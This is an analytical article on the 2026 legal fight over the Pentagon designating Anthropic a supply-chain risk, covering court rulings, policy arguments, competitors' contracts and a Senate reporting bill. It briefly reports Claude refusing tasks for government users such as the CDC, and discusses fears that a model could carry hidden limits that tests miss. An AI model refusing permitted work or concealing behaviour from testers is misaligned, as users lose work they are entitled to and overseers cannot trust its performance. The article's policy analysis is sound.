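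Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

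Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He also expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. The same day Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

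### Two designations and two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, in separate courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

The statute in Judge Lin's case, section 3252 of the US military code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this to mean covert acts and hacks, not an open disagreement over contract terms. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had not given the company notice or a chance to respond first. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was conducting the negotiations, when it should have come from the Pentagon's intelligence under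 secretary. Government lawyers conceded that the statute gave no basis for the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

The second designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review such designations. On 8 April that court refused to suspend it during the case. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So the second designation remained after Anthropic won in California. A week after Lin's August ruling, Michael announced that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain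 risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049) by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. The Pentagon was therefore unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

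The 2018 act refers to "any person", rather than an adversary, who may sabotage or "manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as roughly to operate or control with skill. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the law depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

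Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing from the act's wording and history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She also warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain act |
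| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The wording of the statutes explains only part of the difference between the rulings. A judge could consistently find that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under one law but was a "person" who might manipulate a product under the other. But the courts also disagreed about free speech and fair process, which are constitutional questions.

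Lin and the D.C. Circuit also gave different weight to the same kinds of incident. Lin discussed Claude's refusal of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also found that, in the overseas dispute, an Anthropic executive had only questioned one use of Claude, and that Amodei later told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it. The D.C. Circuit considered uncertainty about the model's performance to be enough, even without proof that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

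On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. It argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. As of 20 November, when Morse wrote, the court had not announced a decision.

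### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. If every supplier decided which lawful missions its software could support, an army with five suppliers would have to follow five sets of rules, and a commander might discover one of them in the middle of an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. A crew facing incoming missiles would not have time to call.

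The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view, writing that it is the president and the secretary "who must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Even a Lawfare essay that found serious legal problems with the designation accepted that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised some concerns about the supplier's reliability.

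Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails and may decline to sell it for a job it cannot do. A manufacturer can set such limits without trying to control its customer's operations. Amodei told the Pentagon that the bans came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about the department's expertise. He said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A supplier has little power to veto a customer's decisions if the customer can switch to another supplier.

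The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. Thayer, who filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. At the hearing in May, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

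The remaining dispute is mainly about the penalty. The Pentagon says that ending its own purchases would not have been enough, because contractors might still build Claude into the systems they supply. This is a real problem, but Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors. The Pentagon therefore has a much stronger case for dropping Claude than for calling its maker a threat.

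### Fitness and authority

The dispute was about both whether Claude is fit for the forbidden uses and who has the authority to forbid them. Testers could help to answer the first question, but no test can settle the second.

Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Testers could check this claim by showing the model recorded scenes with known targets, counting how often it chose the wrong one, adding jamming and decoys, and comparing its errors with those of trained crews. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its results with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations. Directive 3000.09 would also generally require realistic trials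 of an autonomous weapon built on Claude.

Testing would help less with surveillance. Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and testers could measure how often that happened. But Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, and a model that carried out such surveillance without error would make this problem worse. An "any lawful use" clause protects people only as far as the law does, so it will not reassure anyone who thinks surveillance law is out of date.

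The government's arguments also shifted between the two questions. Hegseth's complaint about a veto concerned authority. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. According to an Anthropic court filing quoted by Law & Crime, the Pentagon then said its "true concern" was that the company might secretly build limits into a future model before delivery, and that the department's tests might miss them.

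That concern is reasonable, because testers cannot try every request and a model may refuse only in rare circumstances. But it applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. If the Pentagon's tests cannot find hidden limits in Claude, they probably cannot find them in a competitor's model either. The remaining difference is how far officials trust the company, and they cannot judge its trustworthiness by testing the model.

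A contract could treat autonomous weapons and surveillance separately. The ban on autonomous weapons could end once a body such as the Pentagon's operational test office found that a particular system built on Claude met an agreed error limit. Congress could decide what surveillance to allow, and its decision would bind every supplier and agency. Anthropic might not have accepted such a contract, because it also said that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". But the terms would have shown how much of its objection was about reliability.

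### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Like Anthropic, it described autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance as red lines, but its contract allowed all lawful purposes and tied the limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language against intentionally using the company's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei called the agreement's safety measures "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, though OpenAI was a direct competitor that had just replaced his company.

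OpenAI's wording is weaker than Anthropic's because a change in the law or in Pentagon policy could loosen some of its limits. But OpenAI kept more technical control, since its own safety systems may be able to block a forbidden request, while Anthropic's stricter bans existed only in writing.

| | Limits on use | How the company could enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before March 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | By contract only |
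| OpenAI | Lawful purposes, with limits that largely follow law and policy | By contract and its own safety systems |
| DJI drones | Dealers must not sell to customers who clearly plan military use | By dropping dealers that break the rule |

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Vincent (2026) notes in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that Anthropic was not among them. One developer's ban on a military use therefore did little to keep general-purpose models away from that use, because the Pentagon could turn to other developers that accepted its terms. The ban would work more widely only if most leading developers insisted on it or Congress made it law.

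Drone makers had already faced the problem of enforcing such terms. DJI's dealers agreed not to sell its quadcopters to customers who clearly planned to use them in war, and not to help convert the drones for military use. The company could punish a dealer, but it had no agreement with a volunteer who bought ten drones in a shop abroad and drove them to the front in Ukraine.

A developer can enforce its terms of use more easily on a model that runs on its own servers than DJI can on a quadcopter. When Claude Gov runs on a classified network, enforcement is harder, and the developer's position is closer to DJI's.

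The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the choice harder for developers. A company that cannot enforce a ban has to trust the Pentagon to obey it. But if a company builds the ban into its model, the Pentagon can call that a supply-chain risk, as it did with Claude. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's safety systems might count as a risk if they blocked a lawful request that the Pentagon considered essential. The Pentagon agreed to those systems, which should protect OpenAI for now. If the ruling stands, though, terms of use can separate military from civilian uses only as far as the military customer allows.

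### The Senate's reporting bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require large AI suppliers to tell the Pentagon more about their models but leave the terms of use unchanged. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. Subject to other conditions, they would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million with the Pentagon, so a small firm selling a targeting model for $20 million would be exempt.

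As Vincent describes the bill, companies would have to report on their security practices and who can access the model's weights, as well as any break-ins, sabotage, past evasions of safeguards and unprompted actions by a model. Every 90 days they would certify that the information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour after finding that it was material.

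The deadlines and certificates resemble the reporting duties that civilian regulators impose on manufacturers. They would also give military overseers evidence from civilian use. If a company's model acted without permission while helping an ordinary business, the Pentagon might learn of it within days and could check its own version.

But the reports would go to the Pentagon, and their main purpose is to protect its systems from spies, insiders and other security threats. Banks stressed theft by adversaries, while Gillibrand warned that the department was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The bill addresses Banks's concern better than Gillibrand's. A supplier can report only what it knows, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. If a model on a classified network helped to select the wrong building, its developer might never find out. Hospitals and other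 users of the same model could learn from such failures only if the Pentagon reported them to the developer and to a civilian body such as the Commerce Department's AI testers.
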